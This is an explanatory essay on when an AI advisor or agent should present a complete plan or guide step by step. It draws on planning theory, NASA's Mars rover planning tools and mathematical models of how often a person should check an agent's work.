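# When an AI Advisor Should Give a Complete Plan and When It Should Guide Step by Step

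## Complete plans, step-by-step guidance and checkpoints

People ask AI systems for help with tasks that take many steps, such as moving a business to new software, applying for a permit or finding a fault in a program. The system can write a *complete plan*, which sets out every step before anyone takes the first one. Or it can give *step-by-step guidance*, which covers one step or a few at a time and leaves later steps open until it is clear how the earlier ones went. A printed recipe is a complete plan, while a driving instructor in the passenger seat gives step-by-step guidance. The choice affects how much the person controls, how soon mistakes are found, how much harm a mistake does if it is found late, and who is responsible for the result.

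It also matters who does the work. In the *advisory setting*, the AI system advises and a person carries out the steps. In the *agentic setting*, the system carries out the steps itself, using software tools to run commands, edit files or fill in web forms. An *AI agent* is a system that takes actions in this way. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that the term has no agreed definition. The common features it lists are some independence in planning, deciding and acting, over several steps, towards a goal that the user sets.

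A single product can offer both settings. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes software for scientific computing in which an agent can work at an "assist" level, where it proposes changes and the user applies them, or an "approve" level, where it makes the changes itself but needs the user's confirmation for the riskier ones. The two settings also raise different questions of timing. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes user-led tasks, in which the system has to judge when to offer help, from agent-led tasks, in which someone has to decide when to bring the user back in.

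### Three separate choices

Discussions of AI assistance often fail to separate three choices: how much of the plan the person sees at the start, who carries out the steps, and where a person must approve the work before it continues. The third choice determines where to put *checkpoints*, points at which work stops until a person has reviewed it and decided whether it should continue. A progress message sent while the agent keeps working is only a notification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one such arrangement for long tasks, in which the agent pauses at a checkpoint, alerts a person by email or chat, and resumes once the person has approved. Some engineers use the word differently. In *PACE-SIMS* (2026), which concerns automated laboratory measurements, a checkpoint is a planned pause at which the agent decides, and a person comes in only if the agent cannot resolve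 the problem.

A person can approve an agent's whole plan with one decision (*plan approval*) or decide on each action separately, just before the agent takes it (*action approval*).

Long before language models, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that designers can automate four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A car's navigation system, for example, automates the choice of route but leaves the steering to the driver. Newer accounts often use a single scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out five roles for the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The scale is a convenient shorthand, but a move along it changes several things at once. Between operator and collaborator, the agent begins both to draft the plan and to carry out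 parts of it. The essay's more basic claim, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, holds up better. A very capable agent still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

Existing software shows that these choices can be made independently. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of an agent that browses the web, writes code and handles files. Before the agent starts, the user can edit its plan, ask for a new one or accept it. This is a form of *mixed-initiative planning*, in which a person and a computer build a plan together and either can propose or change parts of it. The developers can separately switch off approval of the plan, the user's part in carrying it out, and approval of single actions. Coding tools that offer a "plan mode" also separate planning from execution. *Plan-Then-Execute*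 (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment based on this separation, with four conditions in which people took part in the planning, the execution, both or neither.

### A clinic changes its software

An invented example makes the combinations concrete. A small clinic moves its appointment records from an old program to a new one, in six steps:

1. Export the records from the old program.
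2. Clean them: remove duplicates and put all dates into one format.
3. Import them into the new program.
4. Compare the new records with the old.
5. Delete the old records, along with the exported file.
6. Tell patients about the new booking page.

Step five is an *irreversible step*, meaning that its effects are impossible or very difficult to undo. The clinic deletes both copies for privacy, so it cannot restore the originals. In step six the clinic sends messages, which IMDA also counts as irreversible. But the clinic can correct a wrong message by sending another, so only the deletion counts as irreversible in this example.

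Suppose the cleaning swaps the day and month in some records without any warning, so an appointment on 3 April becomes one on 4 March. The import raises no error, and the record counts on both sides still match.

In the advisory setting, the receptionist does the work. A complete plan gives her all six steps on one page. She knows on Monday that a deletion is coming on Tuesday, so she can ask the practice manager about it or put it off for a month. But the AI system has no information about how the cleaning went unless she reports it. Under step-by-step guidance, she receives the export instructions, follows them and describes the result. If she mentions that some dates begin with the day and others with the month, the next instruction can deal with that. But she may not hear of the deletion until it is the next step. A plan with one checkpoint also gives her all six steps, but adds an instruction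 after step four to stop and delete nothing until the manager has opened some appointments in both programs and agreed. This gives the manager a fair chance of seeing the swapped dates, although a receptionist in a hurry can skip the instruction.

Now suppose an AI agent does the work. With a complete plan, it shows the receptionist all six steps, she presses "accept", and it carries them out, including the deletion. This is plan approval with no later checkpoint. If the clinic removed the button, she would still have a complete plan to read while the agent carried it out. The agent could instead work step by step, exporting the records and inspecting the file before choosing its next step. If it asks her before each action, this is action approval. If it never asks, she has no plan to read and no set point at which to object. With one checkpoint before the deletion, the agent completes steps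 one to four, stops and shows the comparison, and the software blocks the deletion until the manager decides.

Both complete plans and step-by-step work can have any number of checkpoints, including none. But people who carry out the steps themselves may also notice errors by chance. For example, a receptionist importing records may see a patient listed in March who is due in April. This isn't a checkpoint, because nothing requires her to notice the error, but she loses the chance to notice it if an agent imports the records.

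### Where an approval belongs and what it covers

A checkpoint between steps five and six would come too late for the old records. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, make the general point that approval given after a payment, a message or a change to a record only documents consent to something that has already happened. They would ask for human attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects people other than the one who delegated it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a similar rule, that an agent should turn to a person if its estimated chance of success falls below a set threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds what it may spend on its own.

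Any such rule needs a way to sort actions. Mozannar and colleagues have developers label each type of action as always irreversible (uploading a file), maybe irreversible (clicking a button) or never irreversible (scrolling a page). A person must approve actions in the "always" group, those in the "never" group run without approval, and a language model judges each "maybe" case. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) adds a second test, how much damage the action would do if it were wrong. In the clinic, deleting one cancelled appointment is as irreversible as deleting the whole archive, but only deleting the archive could do enough damage to justify taking up the manager's time.

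An approval also has a scope. Importing the records may take thousands of operations, and nobody would want to confirm each one. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests that one approval can cover several operations if they stay within its limits, and that any extension needs a new request. Approval of the import would then cover every appointment the agent writes into the new program, but not a change to the billing records it comes across on the way.

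### Control, error recovery and accountability

*Human control* is the extent to which a person can determine what happens by seeing what is coming, changing it, and stopping it in time. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, distinguish interruption, which halts the agent, from takeover, which puts the user in charge of the work itself. They add that much depends on what happens to actions already under way. One measure of control is the share of consequential actions that a person had a real opportunity to prevent. Another is how many further actions go through after someone presses "stop". Researchers can also count the changes that people make to a plan, though a person who changes nothing may have been satisfied with it. A stop button alone gives limited control because it helps only someone who has already noticed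 that something is wrong.

*Error recovery* means discovering and repairing a mistake. Zhou and colleagues divide it into confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redoing. In the clinic, the manager opens some appointments and sees wrong dates, traces them to the cleaning, and has the date rule fixed; then steps two to four run again. An observer can record how long each part takes, how many steps passed before the mistake was discovered, and what the clinic has permanently lost. The *detection rate* is the share of real errors that a person notices at a checkpoint. If the manager sees ten wrong appointments and notices six of the errors, her rate is 60 per cent. Calculating the rate requires knowing the total number of errors, so experimenters usually plant the errors themselves. The detection rate, the time a check takes, and the time and effort needed to redo work can be used to calculate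 how often checking is worthwhile.

*Overreliance* means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) contrasts it with under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice, and calls reliance appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Agreement with the system is a poor measure of reliance because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, a person may have reached the same judgement independently. An experimenter can avoid this problem by asking for the person's answer before showing the advice.

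He and colleagues measure participants' trust in plans, which is close to reliance. They rate each plan from 1 to 5 and ask participants whether they trust it to give a correct outcome. Trust counts as calibrated if a participant trusts a plan rated 5 or distrusts one rated lower. This standard is strict because participants are expected to distrust a plan with even one wrong detail. The researchers score execution separately, against a correct sequence of actions.

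*Rubber-stamping* is approving something without examining it. It can lead to overreliance, but either can occur without the other, since a careful reader may accept a plausible but wrong plan and a careless one may approve a plan that happens to be right. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, describe users who face dozens of requests in one task as "OK-button machines". To detect rubber-stamping, IMDA recommends that organisations track how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how long reviewers take. Both figures are ambiguous on their own. A reviewer who rarely objects may be inattentive or may be supervising an agent that rarely errs, and an organisation can tell which only if it knows how many errors there were to catch.

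*Accountability* is narrower than openness. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article on European government, Bovens (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior. His test has seven conditions, which an assessor can check one by one: (1) such a relationship exists, (2) the actor has an obligation, (3) the obligation is to explain and justify, (4) the subject is the actor's own conduct, (5) the forum can ask questions, (6) the forum can pass judgement, and (7) the actor may face consequences.

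The clinic's agent might keep a perfect log showing that it deleted the records at 16:12 with the receptionist's approval. A patient who lost an appointment would still need someone with the duty to explain the loss and the power to fix it. Shi and DiFranzo therefore treat a log as possible evidence in such a procedure, and ask whether one can trace an action from permission through checkpoint to repair and challenge. Accountability can also fall on someone who had no control. *The Law of Stop* (2026) warns that oversight rules tend to push liability onto the frontline human. A receptionist who pressed "accept" on a plan she had no way to judge would be in that position.

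### What each kind of evidence can establish

No single method can settle how these three things depend on plans and checkpoints. Mutlu's course slides *Methodological Choices*, which draw on the psychologist Joseph McGrath, explain that a study aims for generality, precision and realism but cannot maximise all three. Planning theory explains why a plan might fail, and a system built on it shows that a design can work in at least one setting. A mathematical model shows what follows from its assumptions, which may be false. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a checkpoint, but usually on short, low-stakes tasks. Tests of coding agents measure success on chosen problems, while records of daily use capture real behaviour but don't establish its causes. Case reports prove that a failure is possible and may show how it happened, but they are weak evidence of how common it is. An incident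 enters a public database only if someone detects it, attributes it to AI, records it and reports it, and the database then picks it up, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) also cautions that such collections reflect reporting habits more than frequency. Published rules show what an institution requires or recommends, but not whether anyone complies or is safer as a result.

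## Planning theory and its use on the Mars rovers

How much an advisor should decide in advance depends partly on how the reader will use the plan. Early research in artificial intelligence mostly treated a plan as a kind of computer program. Software worked out a sequence of actions from the current situation to the goal, and a robot or a person then carried it out. From the mid-1980s, several writers argued that people do not use plans in this way.

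### What people do with plans

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, made the best-known attack in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She filmed pairs of people using an unfamiliar copier with a computerised help system. The system asked what they wanted to copy, selected a procedure, and displayed the instructions a few at a time, moving on when the copier's sensors detected the change that the last instruction should have produced. It gave users step-by-step guidance, but every step came from a plan the designers had written beforehand. The sensors could detect a pressed button or a closed cover, but not that users were puzzled or had misunderstood what an instruction referred to. When a wrong action happened to produce the expected change, the next instruction appeared, and users took it as confirmation that they had done the right thing.

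Giving instructions one at a time does not make an advisor responsive unless it also gets information about how the last step went. If the clinic's AI system sends the import instructions as soon as the receptionist types "done", the swapped dates will get through just as easily as they would with a printed list.

Suchman still considered plans useful, as one resource among several. Her example was a canoeist who studies a set of rapids and decides on a route. Once in the water, the canoeist responds to the current with skills that no route description contains, but the planning still helps because it puts the canoe in a good position for using those skills.

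In *What Are Plans For?* (1990), the computer scientists Philip Agre and David Chapman made four objections to treating a plan as a program. Finding such a plan can take an impractical amount of computation (Chapman had earlier proved that no program can solve every problem in one general class of planning problems). The world changes unpredictably, partly because other people act in it. The plan has to go into too much detail. And however detailed it is, someone still has to work out on the spot what its words refer to. Agre and Chapman proposed treating a plan instead as a form of communication that helps the reader decide what to do. For example, someone following directions to a railway station may be told to turn left after the church, but they still have to recognise the church, walk around any roadworks, and decide whether a narrow alley counts as a turning.

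If they are right, how much detail to give depends on the reader. "Clean up the dates" may be enough for a receptionist who has managed the records for years, and a longer list could distract her from what she already knows. But the argument is weaker for people who ask for advice because they are new to a task, since they may not have the judgement to fill the gaps.

Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, defended the older school in *Situated Action* (1993). They argued that it had never required anyone to follow a plan blindly, since a planner can look at the result of each action and revise the rest of the plan. They also argued that Pengi, a game-playing program by Agre and Chapman that did not plan ahead, still relied on internal symbols for things such as the bee it was chasing. Suchman replied in the same journal that she had never denied that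 people make plans, and that she was asking how plans relate to what people then do.

The two sides were closer on practice than on theory. Vera and Simon's position permits a complete plan if it includes what to check and what to change when a check fails. The clinic's plan could include a check for dates whose first number is above 12, and a separate cleaning rule to use if there are any. This works for problems the advisor foresees. The plan has no branch for other problems, so the person carrying it out has to notice them.

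In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman gave a different reason for leaving plans incomplete. He described plans as commitments that people deliberately leave partial. People have limited time to think and limited knowledge of the future, so settling every detail early would be wasteful. They still need to settle some things, because their own later choices and other people's arrangements depend on those decisions. A partial plan has to be consistent, and its owner has to work out the means in time. It should also be fairly stable, so that its owner reconsiders it only with good reason.

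This is probably the most useful of the four accounts for an advisor, because it separates what to fix from what to leave open. The clinic can commit to changing programs on Monday, so that staff can arrange their shifts, and can announce that a deletion will follow. It can decide the cleaning rules later, after someone has looked at the exported file but before the import. Step-by-step guidance alone would hide the commitments, while a complete plan would fix the cleaning rules too early. However, Bratman gives no formula for how much to leave open. Suchman's is the only one of these works that reports observations of people following advice, and all of those observations involve one copier.

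### Planning as joint work

If a plan depends on human judgement, it makes sense to involve people while it is being made. Mark Burstein and Drew McDermott make this case in *Issues in the Development of Human-Computer Mixed-Initiative Planning* (1996), which grew out of research on military logistics. People are good at defining the problem and estimating uncertain quantities, while computers are good at searching large numbers of possible plans and keeping track of details. Burstein and McDermott explain that combining the two is difficult because they need a representation of the plan that both can work with, a way of deciding who controls the search, and a way of revising the plan without losing track of earlier decisions. According to the preface to a later *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling* (2005), the aim is to build joint systems that perform better than either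 people or computers alone.

James Allen, George Ferguson and others at the University of Rochester built an early system called TRAINS. A user looked at a map of cities and railway lines and talked with the computer about how to get several trains to their destinations. The user might propose part of a route, and the system might fill in the rest or point out that a city on it was congested. The user could then ask for another route. The developers deliberately kept the route-finding software weak so that users would have to take part. TRAINS showed that a person and a computer could build a plan in conversation, but it could not show that this was better than letting a good route-finder plan the routes alone.

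*PASSAT* (Myers, Tyson and colleagues, 2002) describes a system that divides the work differently, with users building plans from templates that record standard procedures and earlier cases. Eric Horvitz proposed a rule based on expected utility for deciding when software should offer input unprompted.

### How MAPGEN helped to plan a day on Mars

NASA's Spirit and Opportunity rovers, which landed in January 2004, gave mixed-initiative planning a much harder test. A radio signal takes between 6 and 44 minutes to reach Mars and return, according to *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations* (Barrett, Bass and colleagues, 2009), so nobody could steer the rovers in real time. Instead, each rover received commands for a whole sol (a Martian day, about 24 hours and 40 minutes), carried them out and sent back the results.

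The rover thus followed a complete, human-approved plan within each sol, while the team worked step by step from one sol to the next, choosing each new plan after seeing how the last one had gone. Drives were partly an exception, because engineers divided them into short stretches and had the rover check its progress and safety in between.

The ground team built the daily plan with MAPGEN, short for Mixed-initiative Activity Plan Generator. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by its developers Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, is the main account. During the first phase of the mission, the team had 19.5 hours to analyse the latest data, choose scientific goals, build the plan, translate it into commands and check them. The scientists asked for more observations than the rover could make, so that no capacity would go to waste. An engineer called the Tactical Activity Planner then had to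 fit as many as possible into the sol without breaking the safety rules or exceeding the limits on power and other resources.

The planner presented the finished plan at an approval meeting, which served as a checkpoint. Scientists and mission specialists criticised the plan there and were expected to accept it, usually with small changes at most. The planner had to understand the plan, defend it and sign it off. In Bovens's terms, the planner faced a forum that could ask questions and pass judgement.

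The most basic way MAPGEN helped users was by actively enforcing constraints. In *MAPGEN*, Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues give the example of a picture that the rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. Older software let the user schedule the picture outside that window and then reported a violation. With active enforcement, the picture stops at 10:30 when the user drags it later along the timeline.

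The limits are less obvious when activities depend on one another. The software represented each start time as a variable and each timing rule as a bound on the difference between two of them:

l ≤ t₂ − t₁ ≤ u

Here t₁ and t₂ are the times, and l and u are the smallest and largest gaps allowed. A set of such rules is called a simple temporal network. A computer can quickly check whether any timetable satisfies all the rules and work out the earliest and latest possible time for each activity.

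Suppose that a picture must start between 10:10 and 10:30, and that a temperature reading must start at least 30 minutes after the picture but no later than 10:50. Together, these rules mean that the picture cannot start after 10:20. If the picture is at 10:10 and the reading at 10:40, the planner can drag the picture to 10:18, and the software will move the reading to 10:48. The developers called this a *constrained move*. The software kept the dragged activity within its possible range and then adjusted anything that depended on it. It also looked for the valid timetable closest to the previous one, so that a small change by the planner did not rearrange the whole day.

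Some rules do not fit this form. If the rover must not move its arm while driving, either activity can come first, and the software has to pick an order. An ordinary constrained move preserved that order, so dragging one activity pushed the other ahead of it. The developers added a "super-move" that temporarily lifted these ordering choices so the planner could swap the two activities.

MAPGEN offered three levels of help with building the plan itself. A list called the hopper held requests that were not yet in the plan.

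| Operation | What the planner chose | What the software chose |
|---|---|---|
| Plan all | Nothing beyond the requests, rules and priorities already entered | Which observations to include, and all their times |
| Plan selected goals | Which group of requests to add next | Times that fitted the new group into the existing plan |
| Place selected goals | One activity and an approximate time for it | The closest workable time it could find |

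### Why planners rarely used "plan all"

"Plan all" was the closest thing to asking an AI system for a complete plan. People rarely used it, even though Bresina and colleagues report that its plans were near-optimal in the number of observations they contained.

One reason was that the automatic plans tended to lack a structure that a person would find intuitive, and the planner had trouble explaining them to colleagues at the approval meeting. Another version of the same paper makes the stronger claim that the plans did not allow the planner to explain them. Early user tests had already indicated that a plan built entirely by software was too hard to analyse in the time available.

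The software's model also left out much of what made a plan good. Scientists could specify that three images of the atmosphere should be between thirty minutes and six hours apart, but not that they wanted the images as far apart as possible within those limits. The model did not fully cover which observations the scientists would least mind losing, what pattern of power use was acceptable, or how hard it would be to turn a plan into commands. A plan with more observations could therefore be worse than one with fewer.

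These reasons suggest different remedies. If the problem was missing preferences, a richer model would have made "plan all" more useful, but if it was poor explanation, users might have accepted the same plans with a better account of why they looked as they did. The developers considered the need for explanation the clearest lesson, especially when something would not fit in the plan. MAPGEN could produce a minimal set of conflicting constraints, but during planning a set could contain hundreds of items, and only the developers used the sets to understand why something would not fit. They later found ways to shorten the sets roughly tenfold, which could still leave a long explanation for someone preparing for a meeting.

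Planners usually chose "plan selected goals" instead of "plan all". They added a few observations at a time, checking and adjusting the result before adding more. The final plan was similar to what "plan all" produced, but the planners had seen each part go in and could explain how it got there.

This method also left the planner with a usable plan at almost any time, because MAPGEN kept the plan consistent after every addition. If time ran short after a planner had placed twelve of twenty requests, the twelve already formed a valid plan, and the other eight were still in the hopper. Partly finished work is not always usable. A clinic that stops after exporting and cleaning its records has no working system in the new program, even if both steps went well.

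Building a plan in pieces also caused problems. The software ordered the first activities without accounting for the constraints on later ones, so later requests often clashed with those early choices. The developers identify this as one cause of the long lists of conflicting constraints. An advisor that builds a plan gradually therefore needs a way to reopen earlier choices.

Planners using MAPGEN assembled each plan piece by piece, but the rover received it whole, so they could not see the results of earlier steps on Mars before choosing later ones. This experience supports letting people review a complete plan as it is built. It does not show whether they should also wait for the outcome of one step before choosing the next, as in step-by-step guidance, because the signal delay and the daily schedule largely ruled that out on Mars.

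The strength of this evidence is that it comes from people working under real pressure. *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble* (Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues, 2006) reports that the mission had by then used the tools to produce nearly two thousand plans. The developers also had little reason to exaggerate when they reported that people avoided the most automated feature. But they do not say how often people used each operation, or describe the early user tests in any detail. Ai-Chang and colleagues write that MAPGEN let engineers achieve more science in less time than they otherwise could have, but offer no measured comparison. Nobody compared how many errors similar planners missed when given a finished plan and when helped to build one, though a flight-planning experiment with airline pilots came closer to this. MAPGEN's users were also trained specialists who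 had to defend the plan in front of colleagues. Someone who asks a chatbot how to apply for a permit does not have to do that, and may be less troubled by a plan that is hard to explain.

### How later rover tools changed the balance

Planning practice on Spirit and Opportunity changed over time. Five years after the landings, Barrett and colleagues, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) but had not developed MAPGEN, described a process that began with an outline of the whole sol. Staff prepared this "skeleton plan" in a spreadsheet the day before, often in less than 15 minutes, with blocks of time for communication, science and engineering. Scientists then chose observations to fit the blocks and could ask for changes.

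At first, planning one sol's activities took up to four hours. With the skeleton, planning as many as three sols often took less than 45 minutes. Planners spent most of their work in MAPGEN inspecting a plan whose shape everyone already knew. Barrett and colleagues explain that this was possible only after months of operations had shown which features kept recurring. A person may be able to check a complete plan quickly if it resembles many earlier ones, even if an unfamiliar plan of the same length would take hours. The skeleton was also a partial plan in Bratman's sense, since it fixed the framework and left the contents open.

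The outline made some changes harder. Moving an observation from one sol to another broke constraints the team had already entered. The team was still allowed to change the plan, but people rarely asked for such moves because they were difficult and time was short.

MAPGEN was also limited because it always kept the plan consistent with its rules, while people sometimes wanted to work on a plan that temporarily broke them. Mission staff could even formally waive a safety rule if it did not apply to the circumstances or if breaking it would reduce a greater risk. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina and Morris, 2007) reports that the lessons from MAPGEN influenced the planning system for the next rover, Curiosity.

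Aghevli and colleagues describe the new approach, which they were preparing for both Curiosity and the Phoenix lander. One of them was Vera, who with Simon had defended the older view of planning. The user had almost complete control over the timeline, and the software acted as an advisor. It listed violations and tried to explain them, but changed nothing until the user selected "Fix Violations". It then marked every activity it had moved, and the user could undo the changes. On Phoenix, the software could find many conflicts from names, times and timing rules alone, without a model of the spacecraft. The 2006 paper describes a design based on observation and user tests, but does not measure whether it led to better plans.

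Perseverance, which landed in February 2021, took automation further than MAPGEN had. People edited a shared plan in a program called COCPIT, and an authorised user could lock the plan to prevent changes after the final review. Deliz, Connell and colleagues, in *COCPIT*, distinguish between *planning*, deciding which activities to include and under what conditions, and *scheduling*, giving each one an exact start time. At the beginning of the mission, people set the start times too. A scheduling program on the ground, Copilot, added the periods when the rover's computer had to be awake and the heating its instruments needed. *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) describes a companion tool that shows why an activity did not fit, where possible by displaying the smallest sets of conflicting constraints. This was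 close to the kind of explanation MAPGEN's users had lacked.

In October 2023 the mission moved scheduling onto the rover. People now send a plan with priorities, allowed time ranges and conditions, such as taking certain images only after a drive has finished. The rover's software chooses the exact times and reschedules when an activity fails or ends earlier or later than expected. This is the agentic setting, since people approve the activities and the limits but not the final timetable before the rover acts on it.

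The change was prompted by uncertainty about how long activities take. Planners on Earth had to allow generous time and energy for each one, and the rover often sat idle when it finished early. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports that by 25 September 2025 the onboard planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols, with 10,688 rounds of scheduling. That is about 28 rounds per plan, far too many for people on Earth to approve individually. Teams could also mark activities as optional, to be done only if resources were left over. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, 96 per cent of these optional activities succeeded, adding about 7.7 per cent to the activities the teams had requested outright. No anomaly forced the mission back to fixed timetables. These figures come from the developers and measure productivity and reliability, not how well people would have caught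 a bad schedule.

The mission introduced the system gradually, running three short trials on Mars in 2023 and training more than 150 staff before regular use began. Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*, explain that early plans included extra constraints that kept activities in a set order and limited how far they could move in time. The ground software could simulate what the rover was likely to do, and afterwards reconstructed the timetable the rover had followed. Connell and colleagues found that agreeing on the new process and earning trust were often harder than writing the software.

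The success of the onboard planner is compatible with the experience with "plan all", because "plan all" also decided which scientists got their observations, using a model that omitted many of their preferences. On Perseverance, people still make that decision. The software mostly decides when things happen, using information about temperature, energy and finished activities that people on Earth receive only later. Together, the two cases suggest delegating a choice when the system has better information about it and people can state in advance what would be unacceptable. People need to take part when the choice involves competing preferences that nobody has written down.

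More recently, language models have begun to do some of the planning. Generative AI planned the routes for two of Perseverance's drives, on 8 and 10 December 2025, work that NASA says human route planners normally do. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that engineers used the company's model Claude to plot a path of about 400 metres through a field of rocks. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* says the model used the same images and data as human planners and produced waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Engineers can compare such a route with images of the terrain, which is probably easier than judging whether a full day's plan has handled a dozen scientific requests sensibly. The two drives show that a model can plan a usable route, but they are far too few to show how often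 it would plan a dangerous one.

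## Calculating how often a person should check

The rover teams approved one plan per sol, largely because the signal delay left them little choice. A receptionist working with an AI system can check after every step, after every tenth, or only at the end. Mathematical models can estimate which is best from how reliable the steps are, how long a check takes, and how much harm a mistake does if it is found late.

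### How errors accumulate

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ. This chance falls as n grows, an effect known as *compounding error*. At p = 0.95, the clinic's six steps would all succeed about 74 per cent of the time, and a 20-step task would succeed only about 36 per cent of the time. At p = 0.99, the 20-step task would succeed about 82 per cent of the time.

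The philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He measured a task's length by how long a person would need to do it. If the risk of failure is the same for every minute of that time, an agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It would succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks about a third as long. Ord withdrew the hypothesis of constant risk in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the risk falls as a task continues.

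The newer reading is doubtful too. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the risk appear to fall even if it is constant or rising within each task. Zhao also gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of arithmetic. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a chain of 48. The main cause seems to have been the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. If other models behave the same way, giving an agent only the material for its next few steps may make those steps more reliable. Pausing an agent that already has the whole task in its prompt would not help in this way.

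### How far apart to put the checks

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Each step takes *a* minutes and each check takes *c* minutes. A person checks after every *k* steps, always notices if something is wrong, and then has the whole block of *k* steps redone. One attempt at a block, including the check, takes k × a + c minutes. It succeeds with probability pᵏ, so a block needs 1/pᵏ attempts on average. Dividing by the number of steps gives:

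cost per step = (k × a + c) / (k × pᵏ)

The table shows the result in minutes if a step takes one minute and a check takes two.

| Steps between checks | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 3.03 |
| 5 | **1.81** | 1.47 |
| 13 | 2.25 | **1.31** |
| 20 | 3.07 | 1.34 |

The best interval between checks is 5 steps at p = 0.95 and 13 at p = 0.99. At p = 0.95, checking after every step takes about as much time overall as checking after every 20, because the time saved on checks is spent redoing failed work. Small departures from the best interval add little time. But someone who checks every 13 steps because they think p is 0.99, when it is really 0.95, spends 24 per cent more time than necessary. Someone who checks every 5 steps when p is really 0.99 spends 12 per cent more.

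Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, analyse the same formula and give an exact expression for the best spacing. With r = c/a and β = −ln p, it is:

k* = ½ × (√(r² + 4r/β) − r)

For the numbers above, this gives 5.3 and 13.1. When errors are rare and checks take fairly little work, k* is close to the square root of r/(1 − p), so making errors four times rarer only about doubles the best spacing. Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, using 16-step arithmetic chains on which it made an error in about 5 per cent of steps. They counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 times as much work as a step. Of the spacings they tried, those requiring the least total work were 4, 8 and 16 steps, as they had predicted. However, their checker was a program that never made a mistake.

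The square-root rule comes from computing, where long calculations periodically save their state so that a failure does not force a complete restart. *Assessing general-purpose algorithms to cope with fail-stop and silent errors* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, 2014) extended the rule to errors that stay hidden until a check detects them, like the swapped dates in the clinic. The rule also requires a saved state to return to. If the receptionist overwrites the exported file while cleaning it, a later check can reveal the problem, but she will have to export the records again.

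The answer also depends on whose time counts. When the AI only advises, *a* is the person's own working time, but when an agent does the work, the person may be doing something else. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm where AI carries out a chain of steps, a worker reviews the last output, and only the worker's time counts. The expected human time is the time for one review divided by the probability that every step succeeds. In the example above, leaving out the agent's time increases the best spacing between checks at p = 0.95 from 5 steps to 19 or 20. The person then spends 17 seconds per step instead of 31, although the work as a whole takes much longer.

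Demirer and colleagues also show that letting AI attempt a step it usually gets wrong can save time. In one example, AI succeeds at three steps with probabilities of 95, 30 and 90 per cent. If AI attempts all three and a person reviews the result, the work takes 15.6 units of time, compared with 35.4 if a person does the first two. But AI gets all three steps right only about a quarter of the time, so the reviewer has to reject roughly three attempts out of four. Accepting some of those failed attempts would lose much of the time saved.

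Both models assume that reviewing a long block takes no longer than reviewing a short one. This is plausible if a quick look at the final result is enough, but not if the person has to read everything. If a check takes one minute plus 12 seconds for every step in the block, checking five steps still takes two minutes, but the best spacing at p = 0.95 falls to 4. If the time for a check is proportional to the length of the block, with no fixed part, it is best to check after every step, as Zhao and colleagues note. A good summary can therefore justify fewer checks, provided that the errors are still visible in it.

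### Before an irreversible step

The cost per step covers only mistakes that someone can put right by redoing the work. For an irreversible step, a check beforehand pays when:

detection rate × chance of error × loss > cost of the check

The left-hand side is the average loss that the check prevents. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the clinic's data cleaning has swapped some dates. If the clinic finds out only after deleting the old records, staff will spend 40 hours (2,400 minutes) phoning patients to reconstruct their appointments. Without a check, the expected loss is 5 per cent of 2,400 minutes, or 120 minutes. The manager's check takes 30 minutes, and its detection rate is the chance that she notices the problem if it exists.

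| Detection rate | Loss prevented (minutes) | Gain after the cost of the check | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 108 | +78 | 12 |
| 60% | 72 | +42 | 48 |
| 25% | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| 10% | 12 | −18 | 108 |

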